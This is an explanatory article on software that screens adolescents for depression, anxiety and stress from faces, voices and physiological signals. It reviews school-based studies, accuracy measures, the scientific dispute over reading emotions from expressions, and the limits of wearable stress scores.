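# Emotion-recognition systems for screening adolescents' mental health: validity, errors and the duty of care

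## What is emotion-recognition screening of adolescents?

Emotion-recognition screening uses software to look for signs of stress, anxiety or depression in young people by inferring their emotional states from their faces, voices, movements or bodily signals. Screening means testing people who have not sought help, to decide who needs a fuller assessment. The technology comes from affective computing, the research field that builds systems to detect, interpret or respond to emotion. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the field in 1997 (Schlicher, Li and colleagues, *Emotionally adaptive support*, 2025).

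### From a recording to a flag

In *Faces of the Mind*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built models that estimate a child's depression, anxiety or stress from a video of the child reading aloud. In autumn 2022, they recruited 11,427 pupils aged 10 to 18 at 11 schools in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. The pupils filled in a questionnaire about their mood in their school's computer classroom. Then they moved to a quiet, well-lit room, sat about 20 centimetres from a tablet and read aloud "The North Wind and the Sun", a fable chosen because it is emotionally neutral. The tablet filmed them for about five minutes. The researchers built the models from complete data on 8,281 pupils, after excluding videos with masked or half-visible faces and questionnaires completed too fast or too slowly.

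A later Chinese project added speech. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdoDAS*, ran an open competition on recordings of 6,000 children and adolescents from ten schools. Each child read a set passage aloud, then talked about the previous day, a happy memory and a sad one. *DASWeave* (2026), which describes a system built on these data, reports that every child read the same fable. Because the words are the same, differences between the readings lie in how the children speak and move. The open answers also capture each child's own words and spontaneous behaviour.

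The software first turns a recording into features, which are numbers that describe it. For the face, the Jiangsu team used OpenFace 2.0, a toolkit that finds the face in each frame, tracks points on the eyebrows, nose and mouth, and estimates where the eyes are pointing, how the head is turned and which small facial movements are occurring. The team then summarised each measurement over the whole video by its average, range, variability, rate of change and so on. One feature might be how much a student's gaze angle varied during the reading. Each video had 8,508 features.

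The AdoDAS audio features record when a child is speaking and when silent, which captures pauses, and include a standard set of acoustic measures covering pitch and loudness. Software can also estimate heart rate from video, because each beat pushes blood into the skin and slightly changes the colour of the light it reflects. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (Guan and Yin, 2026) reviews this technique, called remote photoplethysmography, alongside the facial methods. Wearable devices measure the pulse through contact with the skin, and some also measure electrodermal activity, the changes in skin conductance that come with sweating.

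The features then go into a model, a program that learns a rule linking them to an answer. During training, the model receives the features of thousands of pupils together with each pupil's questionnaire result, and the training process adjusts the rule until the model's outputs come close to those results. One type in the Jiangsu study, the random forest, builds many decision trees on different samples of the data and takes a majority vote. The researchers then test the finished model on pupils whose data were not used in training. Luo and colleagues used 4,200 children for training, 600 for tuning and 1,200 for the test. They kept all four recordings of a child in the same group, because a model could otherwise do well by matching a child's recordings in the test to others from its training data.

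The model gives each new pupil a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system flags the pupil as possibly in distress or at risk. A lower threshold flags more of the pupils who are unwell, but also more of those who are not. AdoDAS set its threshold at 0.5 for every team so that results would be comparable, and Luo and colleagues point out that this value was not clinically selected. A school would have to choose its own threshold, taking into account roughly how many flagged pupils its staff could see.

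### A passing emotion, a lasting symptom, a disorder

The phrase "emotion recognition" covers tasks that are easy to confuse. A system may try to recognise a momentary state, such as the stress of doing mental arithmetic while being watched. It may instead estimate a symptom level, meaning how low or anxious a person has been over a week or two. Diagnosis is a separate task. According to Guan and Yin, a clinician weighs how long symptoms have lasted, how far they impair daily life, other illnesses, medication, and which other conditions could explain the symptoms. The structured interview that Xu and colleagues call the gold standard for diagnosis takes one to two hours.

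The Jiangsu and AdoDAS models are designed for the middle task, which is to estimate a questionnaire score covering a longer period from a few minutes of behaviour. Those few minutes can be misleading. A girl who quarrelled with a friend at breakfast may look wretched at ten o'clock without having depression, and a boy with depression may read a fable aloud calmly. Researchers disagree about whether the signals carry enough information for such an estimate. Luo and colleagues describe the outputs as "screening signals and research measurements, not diagnoses".

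### The questionnaires behind the scores

Researchers train and test every such model against a reference standard, a measure they treat as the truth. For adolescents this is usually a self-report questionnaire.

The DASS-21 has seven items each on depression, anxiety and stress. The respondent rates every item from 0 to 3, and the scorer doubles the sum for each scale, giving a range of 0 to 42. Scores of 10 or more for depression, 8 or more for anxiety and 15 or more for stress are above the normal range. Its developers distinguish these scores from psychiatric diagnoses.

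The PHQ-9 covers only depression. Its nine items give a total between 0 and 27, and 10 is the usual cut-off for a positive screen. The 25 items of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) cover emotional symptoms, conduct, hyperactivity, trouble with peers and helpful behaviour. The SDQ has versions for parents, teachers and young people, so an adult's view can be compared with the pupil's.

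The cut-off for a positive case determines what a model learns to detect. In AdoDAS, every child who reported at least mild symptoms on a form counted as positive, which gave rates of 21.58 per cent for depression, 28.25 per cent for anxiety and 12.90 per cent for stress. The same cut-off gives about 24, 35 and 18 per cent in the Jiangsu sample. *Validation and psychometric properties of the Depression Anxiety Stress Scale for Youth* cites 2022 data for Chinese children aged 6 to 16 with much lower rates, 3.0 per cent for depression and 4.7 per cent for anxiety. The younger children in that group explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to different definitions of a case.

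### How researchers express accuracy

Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 have depression by the reference standard. The software flags 250 pupils: 70 of the 100 with depression and 180 of the 900 without it. The 180 are false positives, and the 30 pupils with depression whom the software missed are false negatives.

| Measure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened group that has the condition | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
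| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the test flags | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged | 720 of 900, or 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 70 of 250, or 28% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 2 × 0.70 × 0.28 ÷ (0.70 + 0.28) = 0.40 |
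| AUROC | Chance that a random affected person scores above a random unaffected one | Two affected pupils score 0.8 and 0.4, two unaffected pupils 0.6 and 0.2; three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, or 0.75 |

For a pupil who has just been flagged, and for that pupil's parents, the positive predictive value is the number that matters, and it does not belong to the software alone. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for the base rate, Guan and Yin give it as

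PPV = (Se × π) ÷ (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

The rarer the condition, the larger the share of positive results that are false. So software that is tolerable in a clinic, where many patients are ill, can flag mostly healthy people in a school.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate or require a threshold. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means that every affected pupil is ranked above every unaffected one. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing models, but it does not show how many pupils a school would wrongly flag. F1 does depend on the threshold and the base rate, and it ignores the 720 pupils whom the software correctly did not flag. AdoDAS ranked its teams by F1 and used AUROC to break ties.

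### Why people want it

Screening teenagers for depression is already routine medical practice in some countries. In the United States, paediatric guidelines quoted in *Comparison of Adolescent Depression Screening Using Orally Administered Versus Written Self-Report Scores* recommend a self-report questionnaire every year from the age of 12. The argument for screening everyone is that many young people never come forward themselves. *Application of the “hospital-school-home-community” integrated mental health service model*, which describes a programme in Chongqing, China, acknowledges that screening in schools is controversial but argues that some young people would be missed without it.

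Sensors might provide information that doesn't depend on the answers people choose to give. In the interviews and focus groups reported in *Perceived Facilitators of and Barriers to Implementation of a Decision Support Tool*, some adolescents said they had filled in depression screens inaccurately to avoid treatment or because they feared others would find out. Parents worried about exaggeration as well as concealment. Paediatricians in the same study acted on a positive result but were not reassured by a negative one. In *An AI-based intelligent diagnosis system for adolescent mental health*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that stigma also leads to under-reporting on the PHQ-9 in China. Their remedy is to analyse what adolescents write, which is a different technology.

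The other argument for screening is the shortage of staff. 何 (2026), in *孩子的心事，广州接住了*, a newspaper report on schools in Guangzhou, describes schools of several thousand pupils with only one or two psychology teachers, a situation the city wants to change. Even at one well-staffed school there, the ratio is one psychology teacher to 900 pupils. Software that could sort pupils in minutes would let these teachers spend their time on the pupils who need it. Löchner, Bolivar and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Personalised Prevention in Youth Mental Health*, see promise in emotion recognition for helping adolescents early, but say that AI has not yet closed the gap in care.

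Emotion-recognition screening saves staff time only when it replaces an interview, because a questionnaire also takes minutes and needs no clinician. Proponents also hope it will detect pupils who answer questionnaires dishonestly, but the models learn from questionnaires, so a pupil who hides distress on the DASS-21 enters the training data as a healthy child. Guan and Yin note that a model can reproduce questionnaire labels, including their systematic errors. If most pupils answer honestly, a model may still learn from them what distress looks like and pick out the few who conceal it. But a study that uses the questionnaire as its reference standard would count each such success as a false positive. Only an independent check, such as a clinical interview, could show whether the model detects concealed distress.

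### Where it is in use

The clearest recent deployments are in Chinese schools. In autumn 2026, a middle school in Guangping, a county in Hebei province, screened a first group of more than 2,000 pupils with a "smart headband" (李, *广平县 率先运用AI技术为学生心理健康“精准画像”*, 2026). In each five-minute test, pupils answered questions on a tablet while the headband recorded physiological data, and the system compared the two. The county's education bureau plans to test all its pupils and keep a continuing mental health file on each. The local news report describes the results as more objective than those of questionnaires, but it does not name the signals the headband measured or give any accuracy figure.

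A more intrusive variant uses cameras in corridors. 中华网's *校园心理健康管理平台技术路线分化* (2026), a promotional article, describes a company in Anhui province whose system uses a school's existing cameras in corridors, canteens and gateways. The company says the system can detect a pupil's emotional state from tiny vibrations of the head and neck, and that 30 to 60 seconds of video are enough for a report. Staff can then retest a flagged pupil in a computer room or counselling room. The company claims several hundred partner schools. These are sales claims, so they establish little beyond the fact that a firm is marketing the product to schools.

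Many school programmes with "AI" and "mental health" in their names do not screen pupils with emotion recognition. *已服务超5000所学校！安智科技“小智AI空间站”倾听孩子心声* (周, 2026) reports that a counselling booth in more than 5,000 Chinese schools scans a pupil's face only to confirm identity, then relies on questions and conversation. *浙大精中（杭州七院）“七时间精神心理健康大模型” 助力儿童青少年重建身心平衡* (金, 周 and 李, 2026) describes a "large model" for youth mental health in Hangzhou that uses a one-sheet self-assessment of sleep, exercise and other daily habits. The Jiangsu and AdoDAS recordings also took place in schools, but for research and with consent from parents or guardians.

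Clinics still screen adolescents mainly with questionnaires. The 31 primary care practices of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia screen patients every year from the age of 12 with a version of the PHQ-9 for teenagers, according to *Trends in Adolescent Depression and Suicide Risk Screening and Symptom Monitoring*. Sensor-based tools are used in clinics mainly for research. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, compared one such platform with questionnaires at a single centre. *Voice based machine learning for rapid screening* (2026), which analyses the voices of children and adolescents with depression or bipolar disorder, notes that most earlier work was on adults and that few practical tools have reached clinical use.

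Phone-based screening is at a similar stage. *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* proposes that a short voice recording on a website or mobile app could screen people in schools and community clinics. All the study's participants came from one centre in Hainan, southern China, and none had severe symptoms or a diagnosis from a structured interview.

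Wearables have a longer research history, though little of it concerns this age group. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents' Mental Health Care* (2025), a review of 88 studies published up to July 2024, cites one experiment in which adolescents wore sensors during tasks meant to induce positive feelings, anxiety and fear. The experiment aimed to identify those with depressive, anxiety or trauma-related disorders. One of the 88 studies delivered its system through a smartwatch.

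## Can distress be read from a face, a voice or a pulse?

A tool that screens for depression by recognising emotion makes two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is sound. It first infers an emotion from a signal, such as sadness from a boy's downturned mouth. It then infers a possible disorder from that emotion, such as depression from sadness.

The first step fails when the signal has another cause, or when the emotion is present without the signal. A boy may scowl because he is concentrating on a hard word. A girl with depression may smile at the teacher who hands her the tablet, because pupils usually smile at teachers. Even a Duchenne smile, which crinkles the eyes and which psychologists have often taken as a sign of real happiness, is poor evidence of it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, reports that people can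 produce this smile at will when they are unhappy, and that it often conveys friendliness or submission.

The second step, inferring depression from sadness, fails because sadness is much more common than depression. Depression can also occur without obvious sadness. In the diagnostic criteria for adolescents, irritability can take the place of low mood, so a system that detects only sadness could miss a depressed pupil who is mostly irritable.

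*Continuous Wrist‐Derived Heart Rate Correlates With mYPAS Scores*, a small feasibility study, measured children's heart rates as they went under anaesthetic. Among the nine children old enough to report their own anxiety, heart rate had a correlation of 0.62 with how anxious they felt at that moment and 0.00 with how anxious they generally were. With so few children, the first correlation could easily be chance (its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.92), but the pattern is what one would expect if heart rate carries some information about a child's current state and little about their usual one.

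### The case against reading faces

Barrett and her co-authors examined the "common view" that each emotion has its own facial configuration, from which an observer can tell what someone feels. They set four conditions for accepting it. If a frown expresses sadness, sad people should frown often (reliability), and people who are not sad should seldom frown (specificity). Both patterns should hold across studies, situations and populations (generalisability). There should also be independent evidence that the frowning person is sad (validity). Reliability and specificity here correspond to the sensitivity and specificity of a screening test.

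The largest analysis of reliability that Barrett and colleagues cite pools 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent across individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31. This is better than chance, but on their scale 20 to 39 per cent is weak support for the common view, and strong support starts at 70 per cent.

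Most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its supposed emotion, so there is no overall figure for specificity. This is a serious gap for a screening tool. Suppose a pupil is sad a tenth of the time, and the predicted frown appears in 22 per cent of sad moments but only 5 per cent of other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, the 100 sad ones would yield 22 frowns and the other 900 would yield 45, so about two-thirds of the frowns would occur when the pupil was not sad. The 5 per cent is invented, and nobody can replace it with a real number until researchers record faces during ordinary life as well as emotional episodes.

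Field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches suggest that smiling depends heavily on the social setting. In one, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In another, 25 of 119 winners produced one. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did.

Professional actors, whose job is to make feelings visible, do not express emotions consistently either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. The actors' portrayals were moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise, and not for sadness, the emotion most relevant to depression.

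People who look at a face normally know something about the situation. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, taken just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. The expression's meaning changes when the viewer sees the whole photograph and recognises a triumph. A camera in a school corridor records a pupil's face without this kind of context, such as the conversation the pupil has just had.

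The figures on reliability concern brief emotions that researchers tried to provoke, mainly in laboratory experiments on healthy adults. They don't directly measure how a depressed 14-year-old looks while reading a fable, but they do undermine the assumption that software can identify emotions by giving each facial expression a fixed meaning.

### Researchers who find more regularity

Psychologists in the tradition of Paul Ekman, whose "basic emotion" approach has shaped this field for about fifty years, also expect a good deal of variation, so the dispute is over how much regularity there is. They think each emotion has a typical expression, which people then mask, exaggerate or adapt to local custom. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between an emotion and any set of facial or vocal cues.

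*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used machine learning to analyse expressions outside the laboratory, at events such as weddings and sporting competitions. It concluded that the same expressions go with similar occasions in different cultures. The study responds well to the complaint that earlier research relied on small samples and surveys. It gives weaker support for screening, because a link between smiles and weddings does not establish that each smiling guest is happy.

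*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared people's facial expressions with the feelings they reported. Viewers in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. Their expressions predicted the average experience of a video very accurately, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures, though many were subtler in Japan. Individuals still differed greatly in their expressions, and differences in what they felt explained only part of this variation.

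Accurate prediction for groups is compatible with poor prediction for individuals. Suppose each viewer's face has a correlation of r with the emotion a video tends to evoke, and that viewers depart from the pattern independently of one another. The correlation for the average of n faces is then

r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) ÷ n)

The average correlation for individual faces is 0.31 in the analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite. At that level, averaging across 50 viewers would give a correlation of about 0.92, because the differences between individual faces cancel out and the shared pattern remains. Both sides can therefore be right about their own data.

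A school that screens pupils has to judge each one individually from his or her face. Recording the same pupil many times would help somewhat, because the effect of a bad morning would average out. But if a pupil habitually looks blank or cheerful, the system would repeat the same mistake at each recording unless it compared the pupil with his or her own past recordings.

### How distress might alter the voice

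The reasoning behind voice analysis is more physical. Depression can slow thought and movement, which clinicians call psychomotor retardation. A speaker has to plan words while coordinating the breath, vocal folds, tongue and lips. Slower planning would lengthen the pauses between phrases, and slower movement would mean fewer syllables per second. Small muscles control pitch by stretching the vocal folds, which changes their tension and how fast they vibrate. A speaker with little energy or interest may vary that tension less, which makes the voice sound flat.

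Anxiety could push some of these measures the other way. Tense throat muscles tend to raise the pitch of the voice, and an anxious pupil may speak faster. Since many young people have symptoms of both, the effects might partly cancel out in a single recording.

*Objectively Quantifying Pediatric Psychiatric Severity Using Artificial Intelligence* (Caulley, Alemu and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence of the pauses in children. Its recordings of young psychiatric patients reading set passages contained long silences, which the researchers attribute partly to severe depression or anxiety that left some children needing a lot of help to finish. The researchers treated the silences as a problem and tried removing them before training their models, but this barely changed the results for single emotions. That experiment concerned anger, fear and sadness as therapists heard them, so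 it doesn't show whether pauses help to detect depression.

Pauses, changes in pitch and quiet speech also have many ordinary causes. Weak readers and pupils reading in a second language stop before difficult words. A cold can change the pitch of a voice, and a shy child may speak quietly to a stranger. Having everyone read the same passage makes recordings comparable, but the length of the pauses then partly measures reading ability. Free speech avoids this problem, but the topic then varies between recordings. The physical account gives a reason to expect depressed speakers to differ from others on average, but a slow, flat voice is not specific to depression.

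### What the heart and skin respond to

The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, controls heart rate and sweating. Its sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and activates the sweat glands. Its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and produces much of the small variation in time between beats. Stress usually shifts the balance towards the sympathetic branch, so the pulse quickens, the time between beats varies less and skin conductance rises.

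The same shift happens when someone runs for a bus or waits for exam results that turn out to be good, and caffeine can produce some of it. The sensors detect arousal, meaning how activated the body is, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Barrett and colleagues report that in anger, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Pooled analyses of hundreds of experiments have not found a bodily pattern that reliably identifies any single emotion.

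Even arousal and the feeling of stress are only loosely related. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* cites a review of laboratory studies that used a standard stress task. Only a quarter of the studies found an association between participants' reported stress and their cardiovascular measurements. In another experiment, researchers suppressed the autonomic nervous system during a stress task, and people's reports of stress did not change.

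### Smartwatch stress scores against students' own reports

Many watches turn these signals into a "stress score". *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared one such score with the wearers' own ratings. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day they received a phone survey and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes the watch produced a score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. The main analysis covered 730 students and matched each rating with the average score over the surrounding half hour.

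When a student's reported stress rose by one point, the watch's stress score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. A rise from the lowest stress rating to the highest would add about 3 points to the watch's score. At the same level of reported stress, the watch's scores were about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. The standardised association between reported stress and the watch's score was 0.026, close to zero, and the estimate was negative for a substantial number of students. The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the scores to the ratings in time and found the same pattern.

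Exercise during the readings is unlikely to explain this, since the team removed scores the watch had marked as physical activity. Siepe and colleagues suggest that the watch may record excitement as stress, or that bodily stress and felt stress partly differ. They cite a study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The score may also be poor. Garmin uses a proprietary formula, and about 57 per cent of readings fell in its "no stress" range, with an odd cut-off at the top of that range. The researchers speculate that the formula may keep users from being told too often that they are stressed.

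The students rated their stress with a single question and mostly gave low ratings, and the study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The link might be closer in a more distressed group. But among the same students, wearing the same watches, the association between sleep duration and reported sleep quality was 0.26, ten times as large as the one for stress. Careless answers or faulty watches alone would not explain that difference.

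Other studies also suggest that the Garmin score measures arousal. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, describes a study in which the score was associated with moderately and highly intense positive moods, but not with high-arousal negative moods. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate was more strongly associated with reported stress than the Garmin score was.

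Better engineering can remove some of the confusion. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) describes a wearable algorithm that combines several signals and allows for exercise, contact with water and a loose strap. Its developers aim to detect bodily stress and notify the wearer, who can then decide whether the moment was stressful. They too describe the relationship between perceived and bodily stress as modest. If the alert goes to a school instead, it bypasses the only person who can say whether the cause was fear or excitement about a last-minute goal.

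Evidence on teenagers is thinner. In *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood*, Lutz, Veltmann and colleagues (2025) gave Apple Watches to healthy volunteers aged 13 to 20 for two weeks and asked them to rate their mood on a scale of ten emojis. The analysis covered 49 people with an average age of almost 18, so many were adults, and it tested mood rather than a stress score. Average daily heart rate had no significant association with mood, but exercise did. Two hours of exercise in a day, compared with ten minutes, was associated with a mood about half a point higher on the ten-point scale. The volunteers' own ratings of their sleep predicted their mood, but the sleep time measured by the watch did not. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the app used in the study, though the company would have little reason to want the null result for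 heart rate.

Exercise raises the pulse, and in these volunteers exercise was associated with better moods, so a system that treated a fast pulse as distress would tend to misread the days when they felt best. A sensor may measure a pulse precisely without measuring distress, which is a reason to be wary of claims, such as the one made for Guangping's headbands, that sensors are more objective than questionnaires. In an article from Leiden University (2025), one of the researchers behind the Dutch study says the watch's data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

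### Who decides what a child is feeling?

An emotion-recognition system has to learn from examples labelled with emotions, and adults usually supply the labels for recordings of children. The recordings Caulley and colleagues collected are a useful historical example because the researchers reported what happened when the adults disagreed.

Four trained therapists listened to 1,055 recordings of patients aged 5 to 18, all with at least one psychiatric diagnosis, reading scripted passages aloud at home or at school. Most recordings lasted between 30 and 90 seconds. The therapists rated the anger, fear, sadness and happiness in each voice as none, low, medium or high.

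The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For most combinations of therapists and emotions, it was close to zero. Some combinations reached 0.45 for sadness, which the researchers considered acceptable. That standard is generous, since a common rule of thumb sets the minimum at about 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

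To get usable labels, the team merged the four levels into two, "low" and "high". They then treated the therapists' most common answer as the correct one. Models trained on these pooled labels did less well, which the researchers attributed mainly to the lack of consensus. So they also trained a separate model for each therapist, and these did better. The study's best-known result, a positive predictive value of 86 per cent with a sensitivity of 79 per cent, comes from one model trained on one therapist's ratings of sadness. These figures indicate how well software can reproduce that therapist's judgements from the children's voices. Another therapist might have rated the same children differently, and the labels did not include the children's own accounts of what they felt.

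The rating task was hard because the clips were long and often noisy, sometimes with other people talking. Each clip also got only one label, though a child's tone can change from one sentence to the next. Shorter clips would probably raise agreement, and the team planned to use them. But agreement among adults is not evidence that they are right. In the small anaesthesia study, children's reports of their own anxiety correlated at only 0.25 with an observer's ratings and 0.23 with their parents' reports.

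Research on faces has a similar problem. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse three questions: how people move their faces when they feel something, how accurately others read those feelings, and how people respond to an expression whether or not the feeling is real. Most studies use posed faces, which can answer only the last question. A model trained on posed faces learns what people think sadness looks like, so it may do well when tested on other posed faces but poorly on a sad pupil whose face doesn't match that idea.

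### Predicting the questionnaire and skipping the emotion

The Jiangsu and AdoDAS models avoid many of these difficulties because they predict a questionnaire score without identifying an emotion. They can work even if a frown doesn't mean sadness. For example, if pupils with high depression scores move their eyes slightly less while reading, a model can use that difference even if no one understands why it occurs.

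This approach is legitimate, and it answers much of the case against reading faces. The model does not look for a universal sad face, so it does not matter that none exists. Disagreement among therapists does not matter either, because the pupil supplied the answer. Siepe and colleagues similarly allow that a signal from their watches that barely overlaps with felt stress could still help predict later problems, because it may add information that self-reports lack. To find out whether any of these signals predicts well enough to be useful, researchers then need to measure its accuracy in new groups of young people.

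Specificity remains a problem because tiredness, a cold or poor reading can alter the same measurements as depression and give a pupil a high score for the wrong reason. Generalising may even become harder when nobody can explain why a signal correlates with distress, because researchers then cannot guess where the correlation will break down and have to test it again whenever the school, the camera or the reading passage changes.

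A model can also score above chance by estimating age and sex from a face instead of detecting distress. If older girls in a sample report more symptoms than younger boys, for example, the model can predict more symptoms for any older girl, regardless of how she feels. Researchers can check for this by building a second model from age and sex alone and measuring how much adding the video improves its predictions.

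Predicting a questionnaire score without first inferring emotion also means that a vendor can present a flag only as an estimate of that score. The camera company in Anhui claims to detect emotional states themselves, so it would need evidence for both inferences. A counsellor can ask a pupil about having marked "I felt that life was meaningless" on the DASS-21, but a score predicted from thousands of facial measurements gives the counsellor little to start from.

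## How accurate are these systems on adolescents outside the clinic?

The main evidence comes from four studies of young people who had not come to a clinic for help. Three took place in Chinese schools, and the fourth used a Dutch cohort from the general population. Models that used only the face did slightly better than guessing. The best systems, which also used pupils' voices and the words they spoke, ranked a child with symptoms above a child without them about 77 to 80 per cent of the time. None of the studies tested a finished model on young people from a new place, which is where a school that buys such a system would need it to work.

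### Faces in the Jiangsu schools

In 2024, Xu and colleagues published what they describe as the first large-scale study of facial expressions and mental health. They divided 8,281 pupils by DASS-21 score into "normal" and "abnormal", separately for depression, anxiety and stress, and trained models to tell the two groups apart from facial measurements. Everyone with at least mild symptoms counted as abnormal, which was 1,965 pupils for depression, 2,923 for anxiety and 1,474 for stress. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the data are split into ten parts and each part is used to test a model trained on the other nine.

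Every model had an accuracy between 0.5 and 0.6. Accuracy is the share of pupils whom a model puts in the right group, and what counts as a good value depends on how many of them have symptoms. The study's other figures suggest that the models were tested on an even mix of pupils with and without symptoms, so guessing would score 0.5. In the full sample, 24 per cent had symptoms of depression, and a program that called everyone normal would score 0.76. With that mix, the depression model's sensitivity and positive predictive value, both just above 0.5, would imply an accuracy of nearly 0.8. They fit its reported accuracy of 0.56 only if about half the pupils had symptoms.

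The models did only slightly better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. They scored 0.54 to 0.57 for depression, 0.52 to 0.58 for anxiety and 0.57 to 0.60 for stress.

The researchers then removed the pupils with mild scores and asked the models to separate the normal group from those with moderate or worse symptoms. Pupils close to a cut-off are hard to classify because their labels depend partly on chance. A depression score of 8 is normal and a score of 10 is mild. Because the scorer doubles the total, a pupil can cross that line by answering one question one step higher, so two equally unhappy pupils could easily get different labels. Without the mild group, the lowest "abnormal" depression score is 14, so the two groups differ more clearly in what they reported.

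The improvement was modest. The accuracy of one random-forest model that the team ran on both tasks rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for depression and from 0.56 to 0.58 for stress, but stayed at 0.53 for anxiety. Two deep-learning models that worked directly from the video frames reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69 on the easier task. Both had performed well on small public datasets, and Xu and colleagues concluded that such results may not carry over to larger and more varied groups.

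A school cannot remove its mild cases before screening, because it does not know who they are. In Jiangsu, they made up 37 per cent of the pupils with raised depression scores and 45 per cent of those with raised stress scores. Even if a school mostly wants to find the more serious cases and can accept missing a mild one, the system would still screen the mild cases and either flag them or not. The first set of results is therefore closer to what a school would get.

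Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the scores themselves. Their best depression model was wrong by an average of 4.96 points on the 42-point scale. Most pupils score near zero, so even a crude guess can come this close. In AdoDAS, where the mean depression score was 4.95, predicting zero for every child would give an average error of 4.95 points. The comparison is rough, since the Jiangsu pupils reported somewhat more symptoms, but it suggests that the facial measurements added little.

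The paper is more optimistic about individual features, describing shifts in gaze and changes around the pupil of the eye as "reliable markers of mood disorders". That is hard to reconcile with the near-chance performance of models that used those features. The team tested 8,508 features and kept those that passed a significance threshold of 0.01, but about 85 would pass by chance alone. Some of the highest-ranked features also measure the eyes' height in front of the camera or their distance from it. A student's height and posture would affect these measurements as much as mood does.

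### The AdoDAS competition

AdoDAS is a stronger test because the organisers withheld the questionnaire results that teams had to predict for the 1,200 test children. Teams therefore could not adjust a model until it happened to fit those results, as researchers can do, often without noticing, when they hold all the data. Luo and colleagues received 191 registrations, and 95 teams produced eligible entries for the screening task. The organisers also withheld the raw recordings to protect the children, so every team worked from ready-made features. A model trained on the original video and sound might do better.

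The competition's F1 scores are averages over depression, anxiety and stress. To judge them, it helps to know what a useless system would get. Suppose a system flags every child. Its sensitivity is 1, and its positive predictive value is the base rate p, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × p ÷ (1 + p) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

At the AdoDAS base rates, this gives 0.35 for depression, 0.44 for anxiety and 0.23 for stress, an average of 0.34. The AUROC is 0.5, because a system that gives every child the same score cannot rank them.

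| Entry | Mean F1 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every child | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Organisers' baseline, audio only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Organisers' baseline, video only | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Organisers' baseline, audio and video | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Median team | 0.42 | – |
| Third place | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Second place | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| First place | 0.59 | 0.77 |

More than half the teams scored below the organisers' audio-visual baseline. Some of them may have ranked the children fairly well but scored poorly because the threshold was fixed at 0.5. Only 13 per cent of the children had raised stress scores, so a model that gave realistic probabilities would seldom put a child above that threshold, and would get a low F1 because it flagged so few. Teams could avoid this by rescaling their outputs, and Luo and colleagues say that such adjustments are part of what the competition measured.

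The winning score is clearly better than the baseline. An F1 of 0.59 could mean, for example, that a system misses 41 per cent of the children with symptoms and that 41 per cent of its flags are false. *Bridging the gap between subjective and objective measures* (Zeng, Yang and Kuang, 2026) reports a much higher F1, 0.95 to 0.97, for adolescents recruited through a clinic.

The gap of 0.007 between first and second place means very little, since only about 155 of the 1,200 test children had raised stress scores and a few different answers could have reversed the order. A school would choose its own threshold, so how well a system ranks pupils matters more to it. The runner-up had the highest AUROC, which measures this ranking, of the top five systems.

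Averages also hide differences between the three conditions. The organisers' video-only baseline had an F1 of 0.48 for anxiety, 0.44 for depression and 0.31 for stress. The score for anxiety was highest mainly because anxiety was the most common condition. Compared with flagging every child, the baseline gained only 0.04 for anxiety and about 0.08 for each of the other two.

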